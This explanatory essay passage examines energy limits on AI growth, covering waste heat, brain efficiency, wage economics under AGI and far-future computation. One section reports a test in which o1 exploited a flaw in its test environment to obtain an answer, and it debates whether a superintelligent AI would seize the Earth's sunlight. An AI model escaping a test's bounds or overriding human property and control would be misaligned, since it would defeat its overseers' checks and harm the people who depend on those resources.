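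At anything like today's efficiency, AI cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long. Ostrovsky reports that the power requirements of data centres for AI have been roughly doubling every year. Starting from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, seven more doublings would take AI past the world's present electricity consumption before the end of 2032.

Sharma finds a similar limit for training. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2035 with no improvement in efficiency, a single run would use about 6,700 TWh, almost a quarter of the electricity the world used in 2025. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would cut that to 67 TWh.

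Energy could therefore slow AI's growth within a decade. This conclusion is much weaker than the rival claim, because AI use would already be high when its growth slowed. Suppose AI took over the work of a billion people, each working 2,000 hours a year. If it used 50 watt-hours for each hour of expert work, as in the software tasks, it would need about 100 TWh a year, around a fifth of what data centres used in 2025. Those tasks are unusually well suited to AI, and the figure excludes training. But even if the average job needed 50 times as much energy, the total would be 5,000 TWh a year, about as much as the IEA expects world electricity supply to grow in five years.

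AI will also change how much energy the rest of the economy uses. The IEA estimates that known applications, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) a year by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. It expects economic growth caused by AI to raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent, which could cancel the saving.

### How much computing the Earth could power

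Sharma uses his formula for the computing a civilisation can sustain to calculate an upper limit for the present energy supply. If all 2 × 10^13 watts went to AI hardware performing 10^12 operations per joule, the hardware would perform 2 × 10^25 operations a second. He attributes 10^15 to 10^17 operations a second to one brain, so this total equals 2 × 10^8 to 2 × 10^10 "brain-equivalents", or between one for every 40 people and about two and a half per person.

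Nobody could use all of the world's energy this way, since people also need food, heating and transport. Sharma estimates that AI hardware in 2024 could perform between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 operations a second. The limit is thousands of times higher, so he concludes that today's use of AI depends more on how people choose to use energy than on how much they have. Sharma stresses that a brain-equivalent is a unit of computing, not a mind. A machine with one brain-equivalent of computing could do far more or far less useful work than a brain, depending on its software.

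More efficient hardware would greatly relax the energy limit. Running one brain-equivalent for each of ten billion people would take half of the world's present energy supply at 10^13 operations per joule, 5 percent at 10^14, and 0.5 percent at 10^15.

Davidson and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and could use about a hundred times that share. They also estimated that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these changes would increase the energy available to AI by a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Solar collectors in space that captured all of the Sun's output would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

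AI has already used up some of the first factor. Gartner estimates that AI servers will take about 0.6 percent of the world's electricity in 2026, so a rise to 30 percent would be a factor of 50. The 3,000-fold increase is also very generous. Sunlight at the Earth's surface averages about 170 watts per square metre, or 8.7 × 10^16 watts in all. Supplying 3,000 times humanity's present power would take almost 70 percent of that. Panels with 25 percent efficiency could supply only about 1,100 times present power, even if they covered the Earth's entire surface.

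AI could still grow a great deal under less extreme assumptions. At the 11 watts per square metre that American solar farms produce on average, panels on 1 percent of the world's land would generate about 16 trillion watts, five times the world's present electricity use. Panels on 5 percent would generate about 82 trillion. If AI used 30 percent of that, it would have about 800 times the 30 gigawatts its chips needed at the end of 2025. Building this much would take decades and a great deal of storage for nighttime, but it requires no new physics. Realistic growth on Earth is therefore limited to closer to three orders of magnitude than five, before counting any gain in chip efficiency.

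### The limit set by waste heat

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that the Earth's capacity to get rid of the heat from computers will be AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades. They do not attach a temperature to their limit, but a simple calculation gives one:

1. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. At a steady temperature, it radiates the same amount back into space.
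2. The power that a warm object radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a temperature rise of 0.25 percent increases radiation by about 1 percent.
3. If human activity added heat equal to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, the temperature would have to rise by about 0.25 percent to restore the balance.
4. The average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, and 0.25 percent of that is 0.7 kelvin.

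For small additions, the warming is

ΔT ≈ (T/4) × (added heat / absorbed sunlight)

This leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea that absorb more sunlight. Together they would make the final warming considerably larger.

| Source of added heat | Power | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres in 2025 | 5.5 × 10^10 W | 0.00003 K |
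| All human energy use today | 2 × 10^13 W | 0.01 K |
| Stiefel and Coggan's machine that outdoes one person | 9.7 × 10^14 W | 0.6 K |
| 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1.2 × 10^15 W | 0.7 K |
| 10% of absorbed sunlight | 1.2 × 10^16 W | 7 K |

Humanity would have to use 60 times as much energy as it does now to reach the 1 percent level of 1.2 × 10^15 watts. Sandberg found that electricity use has doubled about every 19 years. At that rate, electricity use alone would reach that level in about 160 years. If AI's power use kept doubling every year, it would reach that level in about 15 years, but the electricity supply would run short long before then. Zhu and Zhu are right that the limit exists, but at present the carbon dioxide from fossil-fuel power stations warms the planet far more than the heat from the computers they supply.

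Stiefel and Coggan's highest figure, 7.8 × 10^24 watts, fails this test. Releasing that much power on Earth would raise its surface to about 26,000 kelvin, more than four times the temperature of the Sun's surface.

#### Why solar power differs from fusion

How much heat AI adds to the planet depends on the source of its energy as well as the amount. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atoms or underground, so all of it is new heat. If a fusion plant turned 40 percent of its heat into electricity, every 100 joules of electricity would add 250 joules of heat to the planet, 150 at the plant and 100 at the data centre. Solar panels use sunlight, much of which would have warmed the ground anyway, and move some of that warming to the data centre. Wind power also uses energy that came from the Sun.

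Zhu and Zhu therefore call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe, which is nearly right. However, solar panels are darker than some of the surfaces they cover, so they absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Suppose desert sand absorbs 65 of every 100 joules of sunlight, and a panel placed over it absorbs 90, turning 25 into electricity and 65 into heat. The electricity also becomes heat when a data centre uses it, so the total is 90 joules instead of 65. The extra 25 joules equal the electricity the panel generated. If the ground were dark enough to absorb 90 joules already, the panel would add no extra heat.

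So fusion, often described as nearly unlimited, has a lower safe ceiling on Earth than solar power. If people accepted 0.7 kelvin of warming before feedbacks, fusion plants at 40 percent efficiency could supply 4.8 × 10^14 watts of electricity, almost 150 times present consumption. On Sharma's middle figures, that would power about 48 billion brain-equivalents, or six for every person alive. Solar panels on dark surfaces could supply more with little added heat, until they ran short of space.

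Running computers in orbit would keep their heat away from Earth. But a satellite can cool only by radiating, because a vacuum carries no heat away by contact. At 300 kelvin, a flat radiator facing empty space sheds about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides, so each gigawatt of computing needs about 1.1 square kilometres of radiator. Zhu and Zhu add that an orbiting data centre must last long enough to make up for the heat released by its launch.

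## Whether an efficiency lead would last, and what it would win

Premise 3 is that machines will hold their lead in energy efficiency permanently. AI already uses less energy than people on many desk tasks if we count the energy used by the whole human body, so the premise now depends on whether living minds could catch up. Evolved brains probably cannot, but living tissue redesigned by engineers might.

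### Evolved brains and engineered ones

The human brain has little room to change. The skull limits its size, and a baby's head must fit through its mother's pelvis. The brain's enzymes work properly only within a few degrees of 37 °C. A brain that used more energy would also need more food. Evolution took about three million years to triple the size of our ancestors' brains. Chip designers bring out a new generation of chips every year or two, and they can change the chips' size, materials and operating temperature.

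Engineers can also copy any feature of the brain that saves energy, such as storing memories and computing in the same place, and leave out the wasteful ones. This is a good reason to expect engineered minds to eventually match or beat the efficiency of evolved brains. It doesn't establish when that would happen, and the engineered minds need not be silicon.

Some engineers already build computers from living neurons. In 2022 a team led by Cortical Labs, an Australian company, reported that about 800,000 human and mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes had learned to play a simple version of Pong. At the brain's average power per neuron, those cells would use about 0.2 milliwatts. But they also need equipment to keep them warm and fed, and an ordinary computer to run the game. If all of that drew 20 watts, it would use about 100,000 times as much power as the cells. A larger culture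 could spread this overhead over more neurons, but drafting a contract is a much harder task than playing Pong.

Such a device could be defined as either artificial or living. If it is artificial, the most efficient artificial mind might be made of the same cells as a brain. If it is living, engineers can redesign living minds too, without the limits of the skull and the human diet. The strong claim is therefore plausible only as a comparison between engineered minds and unmodified brains.

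Physical limits affect these two comparisons differently. Suppose no mind can do a certain task with less than one unit of energy. In the invented figures below, engineers improve both living tissue and artificial hardware, while evolved brains stay as they are.

| Stage | Evolved brain | Engineered tissue | Artificial mind | Artificial lead over evolved brain | Artificial lead over engineered tissue |
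|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 times | 10 times |
| Later | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 500 times | 5 times |
| Near the limit | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.01 | 990 times | 1.09 times |

The hardware's efficiency lead over evolved brains grows until the hardware reaches the limit and then stays large, while its lead over engineered tissue almost disappears. Reversible computing could keep the lead over engineered tissue growing, but only if the tissue could not use reversible computing too.

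A lasting efficiency lead for machines would not automatically be a lead over the people who own them, because people can use efficient machines too. Suppose someone directs AI systems that draw 10,000 watts. The person's 100-watt body adds 1 percent to the total, so the team is only about 1 percent less efficient than the machines alone, even if the person contributes nothing. Delay may be a bigger disadvantage than the extra energy, because machines that wait hours for a human decision lose most of their speed.

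### Why a wasteful mind can still win

The argument from energy also depends on efficiency bringing an advantage. Hinton describes how digital minds could outcompete brains despite using more energy. Digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing, but this lets exactly the same model run on different machines. A low-power analog computer would exploit the quirks of its own parts, much as a brain does. What it learned would work only on that hardware and would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation.

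Knowledge in an analog computer could be transferred only by training a newer one to imitate its outputs, which is slow. Identical digital models can each train on different data and then combine what they learned by averaging the changes to their weights. Notes on a lecture Hinton gave in Toronto in 2025, *Frontiers of AI*, describe the same tradeoff, in which digital computation uses more energy but makes knowledge easier to share.

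This sharing is much faster than speech, as a rough calculation shows. A model with 10 billion 8-bit weights contains 80 billion bits. If each spoken word carries 10 bits, a person talking at 200 words a minute would need about 76 years of non-stop speech to convey that many. Much of what the weights contain is redundant, so the gap in useful knowledge is smaller, but still very large.

Sharing can also make up for inefficient learning. Suppose a machine needs ten times as much energy as a student to learn a subject. If a thousand machines each learn a different subject and combine the results perfectly, every machine knows all thousand subjects, and together they have used as much energy as 10,000 student courses. For a thousand people each to learn all thousand subjects would take a million courses, or 100 times as much energy. Real models do not combine what they learn so neatly, and people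 avoid most of this learning by specialising, so a hospital's accountants, for example, do not need surgical training.

Cannell thinks brains are close to a practical limit on efficiency, but he also expects inefficient early AI systems to cover their costs. He imagined 1,000 human-level agents running on 1,000 graphics chips, with each agent drawing a kilowatt, 50 times the power of a brain. He put the cost of hardware and power at roughly $5,000 to $20,000 per agent per year. At that price, the agents would save little on low-paid manual work but might cut the cost of programming or research to about a tenth.

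Wages show how much inefficiency an employer could tolerate. Suppose a worker costs $50 an hour and a machine works at the same speed. With electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the machine could draw 500 kilowatts before its electricity cost as much as the worker. If its hardware cost nine times as much as its electricity, it could still draw 50 kilowatts, which is 2,500 times the power of a brain. A machine a billion times less efficient than a brain would use $2 million of electricity an hour. Cannell and one of his critics agreed that a billionfold gap would make AI uneconomic, but that a hundredfold or thousandfold gap would not.

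### Capturing more energy or using less

In nature, too, efficiency may not bring success. Lotka argued in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922) that natural selection favours organisms that are good at capturing available energy and directing it towards the survival of their species. The organism that uses energy most efficiently has the advantage when the supply is limited. Efficiency still helps when the supply can grow, but an organism that is better at tapping new sources may win.

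Suppose each member of species A needs 1 watt and each member of species B needs 2. If the two species split a 100-watt supply evenly, it supports 50 of A and 25 of B. If B then learns to use a new 300-watt source that A cannot reach, there is enough energy for 175 of B but still only 50 of A, so B is more than three times as numerous despite being half as efficient.

Speed can also matter more than efficiency. Hall and McWhirter (2023), in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, describe how the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton developed Lotka's idea in 1955. They considered two baskets joined by a rope over a pulley, where the heavier basket falls and lifts the lighter one. A very light load rises quickly, but most of the energy becomes heat when the heavy basket hits the ground. A load almost as heavy as the falling basket wastes little energy but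 hardly moves.

If the speed is proportional to the difference in weight, useful power is proportional to

x × (1 − x)

Here x, the load as a share of the falling weight, is also the efficiency. Power is highest when x is one half, and at 90 percent efficiency the system delivers only 36 percent of that maximum. Odum and Pinkerton concluded that systems under competition tend to run at about half their ideal efficiency. But the best load depends on the machine. If the baskets accelerate freely without friction, it is about 62 percent of the falling weight. Hall and McWhirter add that scarcity favours higher efficiency, as Lotka had said.

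Researchers disagree about how far this principle applies. Physics implies that an organism without energy dies, but it doesn't imply that the organism with the most energy leaves the most descendants. Sloths, for example, use very little energy and survive well. Bettencourt therefore goes too far in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* by writing that the principle must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Lotka was more cautious, calling the work preliminary and noting that selection can act only on the types of organism that happen to arise. *What did Lotka really say?* adds that Lotka used "available energy" to mean free energy, not energy in general.

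People decide which AI models to copy and how much power to give them, so artificial minds do not yet reproduce as animals do. People also choose by profit as well as by efficiency. Lotka's distinction still applies to the companies that run the models. When power is short, an efficient model lets a company serve more customers, but a company that can build power stations faster may grow more quickly with a less efficient one.

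### Comparative advantage and wages

Economists have had a similar debate about whether people could still earn enough to live on if AI became better than them at everything. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argued that they could because of comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least.

In Smith's example, an AI using a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. With the same computing, the AI could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using the computing for the appointment would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000. It makes more sense to let the AI do the engineering and the human see the patient, even though the AI is five times as good a doctor.

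This reasoning depends on a shortage that affects AI but not people. In Econlib's *ai and comparative advantage*, humans are limited by time and AI by computing. If someone could cheaply add more computing, the AI could do both jobs. Smith thinks computing will stay scarce for reasons other than energy, and cites a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But he accepts that energy is different, because people need it too. If AI owners bid up its price far enough, people might be unable to afford fuel or food. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that the shortage must be specific to AI, and called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land.

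Horses show that comparative advantage does not guarantee survival. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses in the United States had fallen 70 percent from its peak by 1950 and 85 percent by 1960. The energy horses used does not fully explain the decline. Smith points out that their food had become cheaper, and that the scarce resources were city land for stables and human time to look after them, both of which owners put to more profitable uses.

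#### Why wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, objects that comparative advantage promises people some work but sets no minimum wage. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can replace people in every job, and uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × R^c

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and L is the number of workers, human and artificial. K is capital such as factories, and R is land or another resource that investment cannot increase. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. In a competitive market, a wage equals the extra output that one more worker produces.

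If L and K both grow n-fold while R and A stay fixed, the wage changes by a factor of n^(−c). If c is 0.1, a hundredfold increase in workers and factories would cut wages by 37 percent, and a millionfold increase by 75 percent. Better technology could make up for this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Barnett thinks it may do so for many years, but not forever. Growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

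If all workers are human, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because the workforce would shrink. AGI would replace that floor with the cost of running an artificial worker, which could be much lower. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below human subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses, not results of the formula.

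The model also assumes that one AI can replace the same number of people in every job. A reply called *what about the horses* argues that this is unrealistic. An AI might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists. More AI would then raise each person's output, because people could move to the tasks in which AI has the smallest lead. The essay concedes that the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises. It also relies on two other differences between people and horses: people can use new technology, and they own the AI and can spend the profits on one another's services.

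Restrepo's model gives a more exact answer. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, finds that wages settle at or below the value of the computing needed to replace a worker. AI does not make the worker worthless, because the computing that the worker saves has other uses. Total wages even end up at least as high as before AGI, by the following argument:

1. Move a small, representative group of workers to a zone without AI. They would produce as much there as workers did before AGI.
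2. A competitive economy already uses everyone where they add most to output, so the move cannot raise total output.
3. The workers must therefore have been adding at least as much outside the zone, and their wages match what they add.

Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production also needs scarce land or energy, because the people in the zone would have to outbid AI companies for them. He expects this problem to be limited, since AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

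Even if wages hold up, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero as computing grows, and chip efficiency affects how quickly that happens. Suppose replacing one person takes 10^16 operations a second, so replacing eight billion would take 8 × 10^25. If AI computing reached Sharma's limit for the present energy supply, 2 × 10^25 operations a second, people would still supply up to 80 percent of the economy's total computing by Restrepo's measure. With chips a thousand times more efficient, they would supply at most 0.4 percent.

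### When the price of energy decides

An example can combine Smith's and Barnett's arguments. A commenter on *what about the horses* compared a person who needs 100 watts to live with a better AI that needs only 10. Suppose the person, Ana, and the AI can do the same day's work. Ana's body uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day and the AI uses 0.24, but the AI also needs hardware that costs $10 a day. For simplicity, assume food and electricity cost the same per kilowatt-hour.

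No employer will pay Ana more than the AI costs, so her daily wage can be at most $10 plus 0.24 times the price of energy. Her food costs 2.4 times the price of energy.

| Price of energy per kWh | Highest wage Ana can get | Cost of her food | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $10.02 | $0.24 | $9.78 |
| $1.00 | $10.24 | $2.40 | $7.84 |
| $4.63 | $11.11 | $11.11 | $0 |
| $10.00 | $12.40 | $24.00 | −$11.60 |

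Above $4.63, Ana cannot live on her wages. In general, the critical price is

critical price = H / (B − E)

Here H is the AI's daily hardware cost, B is the energy Ana's body uses in a day, and E is the energy the AI uses. If the AI used more energy than Ana, there would be no critical price, and higher energy prices would help her compete. But at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, she earns almost the same wage whether the AI uses a tenth as much energy as she does or twice as much.

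The cost of hardware determines how soon efficiency matters. If the AI's hardware cost $1 a day, the critical price would be 46 cents. If it cost ten cents a day, the critical price would be below five cents, and Ana could not live on her wages even at today's energy prices. Smith's argument corresponds to expensive hardware, and Barnett's long run corresponds to hardware so cheap that only energy and land are scarce. E should include the energy used to make the hardware, because the cost of that energy also rises with the price of energy.

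Ana needs energy for more than food. If she used 2,500 watts, the current world average per person for all purposes, she would need 60 kilowatt-hours a day, and the critical price would fall to 17 cents. A modest rise in energy prices could therefore lower her living standard, long before prices were high enough to threaten her life.

AI companies might be able to pay a high price for energy. If the AI's daily work were worth $20 and its hardware cost $10 a day, its owner could spend the remaining $10 on the 0.24 kilowatt-hours it uses, or nearly $42 per kilowatt-hour. But a price near that would make new solar farms enormously profitable, and their output would bring the price down. The price could stay high only if something such as a land shortage or a legal restriction prevented people from building more. The work would also lose value as more AIs did it.

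#### What changes if Ana owns the energy

Suppose the AI is still ten times as efficient as Ana, but she owns nine square metres of solar farm. It supplies an average of 100 watts, exactly as much as her body needs. At $10 per kilowatt-hour, she earns $24 a day by selling that energy, and her food costs $24. With 90 square metres she would earn $240 a day and be rich at a price that would have starved her if she owned no panels.

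Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, make this distinction for the whole economy. They expect that under full automation wages would collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but most people would be much better off because they could live on income from investments. This is a reasonable account of what would happen to investors, but people who own little would need transfers. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing its returns.

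So Ana's energy use affects how much she can earn by working, but ownership and law determine whether she depends on those earnings. A tax on AI owners could pay for her food without her body becoming more efficient. If the AI's owner seized her panels, a high energy price would again leave her unable to buy food.

### Whether AI would leave people any sunlight

All these economic models assume that property rights survive. Yudkowsky considers what happens if AI becomes powerful enough to ignore them. He disagrees with people who think a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He argues that having a large supply of something is no reason to give any of it away.

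Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the sky. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he wouldn't necessarily give the money to a stranger.

The argument assumes that at least one AI wants as much energy as it can get. Yudkowsky's simplest reason is commercial. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Yudkowsky also cites a security test of OpenAI's model o1 in which the target computer had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the target and read the answer from it. The test shows that o1 persisted at an assigned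 task, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI would want all the Sun's energy.

#### Trade

People might offer an AI something in return for sunlight. Yudkowsky answers that the AI would agree only if it could not get the same thing for less elsewhere. Comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain by trading what they have, but not that the stronger party gains more by trading than by taking. If the AI can turn sunlight into more of what it wants than people can, it does better by keeping the sunlight.

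If people could produce something the AI valued with less energy than the AI would need, they would be worth keeping as suppliers. The strong claim, if true, removes most of that protection. People might still sell something that doesn't depend on energy efficiency, such as information about human history, but only as long as they remained its cheapest source.

#### Law

AIs that deal with one another may need secure property, and an AI that robbed people might make other AIs reluctant to trust it. That could protect people if the other AIs saw them as fellow owners whose treatment set a precedent for their own. One critic compares this hope to giving property rights to dogs, which could not tell when someone was cheating them. Human governments can enforce limits on AI's use of energy while they remain stronger than the systems they regulate. Smith expects most governments to enforce such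 limits if lives are at stake, and thinks AI owners with robot armies are unlikely to overthrow them.

#### Motives

An AI might also care about people a little. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that even very slight concern could be enough for it to keep people alive, because doing so would take so few of its resources. Critics of the Arnault comparison noted that he has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77. They also pointed out that people would be asking to keep what they already have, which is a smaller request than asking for a gift.

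Yudkowsky answers that Arnault's donations go to causes he chooses, so an AI's generosity would help people only if people were among its aims. An AI with a slight concern for human survival might not devote enough resources to keep the atmosphere breathable. The writer Wei Dai also asks why an AI could not have an equally slight taste for cruelty or for power over others.

Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system does not guarantee that an AI would leave the Earth its sunlight. Whether an AI would be indifferent to people is a separate question that depends on how developers train it. Neither the sunlight argument nor energy efficiency settles that question, since a wasteful AI able to take the Earth's sunlight would have at least as much use for it as an efficient one.

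Efficiency does affect how much energy it would take to keep people alive. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, as Yudkowsky notes, but they need that energy as food. Feeding everyone on maize would take about 4 × 10^14 watts of sunlight at ground level, about 500 times as much. That is still about a trillionth of the Sun's output, and better ways of making food would reduce it.

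## What limits computation in the far future

The last small stars will burn out in about 10^14 years. Any mind that outlasts them will have to live on stored energy that nobody can replace. The physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether such a mind must eventually stop thinking.

### Dyson's plan for thinking forever

Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, argued that life could think forever on a finite amount of energy. He first asked whether consciousness depends on the matter in a brain or only on its structure. If it depends on the matter, life will always need warmth and liquid water, and it will end when the energy runs out. Dyson, who called himself an optimist, assumed that consciousness depends only on structure, so a mind could move into another material that works in the cold.

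The rest of his argument has four steps:

1. A colder mind thinks more slowly. Dyson assumed that a copy of a creature designed to run at half the temperature would live the same life at half the speed.
2. Each thought produces a fixed amount of entropy, and shedding entropy takes less energy in the cold. At half the temperature, each thought uses half the energy and there are half as many thoughts per second, so the mind's power falls to a quarter.
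3. The most heat that a given amount of matter can radiate falls faster still, to an eighth. Below a certain temperature, the mind would produce heat faster than it could get rid of it.
4. The mind therefore hibernates. It thinks for a while, then switches off while its radiator goes on shedding heat. As the universe ages, it spends less and less of its time awake.

In Dyson's example, a society's temperature and the share of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. Each time the universe becomes 16 times older, the society's total experience doubles, and it uses 29 percent of its remaining energy. Its experience therefore grows without limit, yet its energy never runs out. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present humanity would need about 6 × 10^30 joules for all eternity, about what the Sun emits in a few hours.

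A society with a fixed number of atoms would also run out of digital memory. Dyson suggested it could record information in a quantity such as the angle between two stars, which it could measure to more and more digits as the universe expanded. This memory would grow slowly, because each tenfold increase in the universe's age would add the same amount.

### A universe with a lowest temperature

Unlike the universe Dyson modelled, ours probably will not cool towards absolute zero. In 1998 astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and the usual explanation is dark energy, a form of energy in empty space. If its density stays constant, every observer will be surrounded by a horizon, beyond which space recedes too fast for light to reach them. The horizon gives off extremely faint radiation, which prevents anything from cooling naturally below a temperature between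 2 × 10^-30 and 3 × 10^-30 kelvin.

Krauss and Starkman (2000) showed in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that this defeats Dyson's plan. At the lowest temperature, Landauer's bound is about 2.6 × 10^-53 joules per erased bit, and it no longer shrinks over time. One joule is enough for at most 4 × 10^52 erasures, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number.

Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, estimated how much computation is possible in the future. They imagined machines that spread out from one place at almost the speed of light, turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Machines that go more than halfway to the cosmic horizon can never send anything back, and the expansion of space weakens the beams from the rest. Only 1/64 of the energy within the horizon gets home, about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, which is enough to process at most 1.35 × 10^120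 bits. By comparison, *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates that the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 operations so far.

Krauss and Starkman argue that a civilization could not escape this limit through reversible computing, even though reversible computing can avoid erasing data. They reason that a civilization can collect only a finite number of particles, so its memory is finite and it must eventually overwrite old data to learn anything new. A mind that never erased anything could only rearrange the same data forever, which they decline to call life. That is partly a matter of definition, but even such a mind would have to correct errors, which requires erasure.

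They also argued that hibernation would fail in any expanding universe because a sleeping mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will one day break with nobody awake to repair it. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that his main argument holds if the mind is analog instead of digital. The same work notes that his plan still fails if the expansion keeps accelerating.

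All the finite totals above assume that dark energy stays constant, but nobody knows whether it will. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) points out that dark energy may change over time, and that physicists have proposed many incompatible models of it, most of which imply a future fatal to life.

### The case for waiting

If computing is cheaper in the cold, a patient civilization might save its energy for later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, used this idea to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations. They suggested that the aliens are aestivating, which means sleeping through a hot season as some animals do. The reasoning is as follows:

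1. Even a civilization with reversible computers must erase some bits, to correct errors and to prepare blank memory.
2. The least energy needed for each erasure is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings.
3. The coldest surroundings available everywhere are the background radiation left over from the early universe, now at 2.7 kelvin. Its temperature halves each time the universe doubles in size.
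4. In about 1.4 trillion years, it will reach the lowest temperature, about 10^30 times colder than today.
5. A joule saved until then will therefore pay for about 10^30 times as many erasures.

With that multiplier, converting the Earth's mass to energy in the far future could power about 100 times as much computation as the observable universe could today. Waiting also wastes little, because a typical star radiates away only about 0.07 percent of its mass during its life.

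#### What the argument assumes about aliens

The argument depends on civilizations having goals that benefit from more computation. Sandberg and colleagues think nearly all goals do, including happiness and knowledge. They concede that the argument fails if a civilization can turn energy into something it values without computing.

A civilization that expects to be destroyed soon has good reason to use its energy now rather than save it for later, but Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilizations to have removed most threats to their survival. A mind that can switch itself off while it waits would not experience the delay.

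Coordination is harder, because one impatient group could use up the energy everyone else has saved. The civilization must therefore control its own members and defend its territory against outsiders. Such civilizations would also explain why we see no aliens only if they matured long before humanity, spread widely and stayed almost invisible. In a forum discussion of *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, one critic pointed out that if the energy lost from burning stars is too small to be worth saving, a sleeping civilization has little reason to stop a more impatient neighbour from using it. Another argued that groups which use energy to multiply would soon outnumber those which save it, much as Lotka's principle would suggest.

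#### How much waiting could gain in practice

The factor of 10^30 also assumes that a computer can run almost as cold as the sky. A working computer gives off heat, and Wright (2023) notes in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that the temperature of the machine's surface determines the energy needed per erasure. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that even if a civilization the size of a supercluster, a vast group of galaxies, used only one watt, it would stay ten billion billion times warmer than the lowest temperature.

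Running colder therefore means running more slowly. The table shows what a civilization could do with all the ordinary matter in a supercluster. The paper's figures imply that this matter would yield about 1.8 × 10^62 joules.

| When and how it uses the energy | Temperature | Power | Erasures | Multiple of today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, releasing heat into the present sky | 2.7 K | any | 7 × 10^84 | 1 |
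| Over 10^33 years | 7.6 × 10^-6 K | 5.7 × 10^21 W | 2 × 10^90 | 360,000 |
| Over 5.7 × 10^44 years | 10^-8 K | 10^10 W | 2 × 10^93 | 270 million |
| At close to the lowest temperature | 3 × 10^-30 K | about 10^-75 W | 7 × 10^114 | 10^30 |

The paper gives 10^80 erasures for the second row, but its own power and temperature imply 2 × 10^90. In the last row, the civilization needs 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure, so the whole computation would take about 10^132 years. It would also need to store bits in something much lighter than an electron. Sandberg and colleagues consider the third row more realistic, but even that scenario requires matter to last for more than 10^44 years. Some theories predict that protons decay much sooner, though nobody has observed this. If they decay after about 10^33 years, the gain from waiting is closer to 360,000 than to 10^30.

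### Why a patient civilization need not sleep

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the fundamental resource is negentropy, not energy. Negentropy is how far a system's entropy lies below the maximum it could have at the same energy. A hot object next to a cold one has negentropy because heat flowing between them can do work. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of memory, regardless of the temperature of the sky.

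They argue that Sandberg and colleagues tacitly assumed that the entropy from erasing information must go into the background radiation. But today's universe is full of objects at different temperatures, which can also absorb entropy.

#### Two blocks and a heat engine

Their simplest model is a two-part reservoir. Suppose the parts are metal blocks that each take 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin. One starts at 400 kelvin and the other at 100.

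1. An ideal heat engine lets heat flow from the hot block to the cold one and turns part of it into work.
2. The work drives a machine that erases bits and releases the resulting heat into the cold block. No energy leaves the pair.
3. The engine stops when both blocks reach 250 kelvin, the average of the two starting temperatures.
4. The entropy of the blocks has then risen by 1,000 × [ln(250/400) + ln(250/100)], or 446 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2 gives 4.7 × 10^25 erased bits.

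The temperature of the sky appears nowhere in this calculation, so the civilization gains nothing by waiting to do it.

The two blocks now have the same temperature and can do no more work on their own, but they are still warmer than the sky. An engine running between the blocks and the sky can erase at most this many bits:

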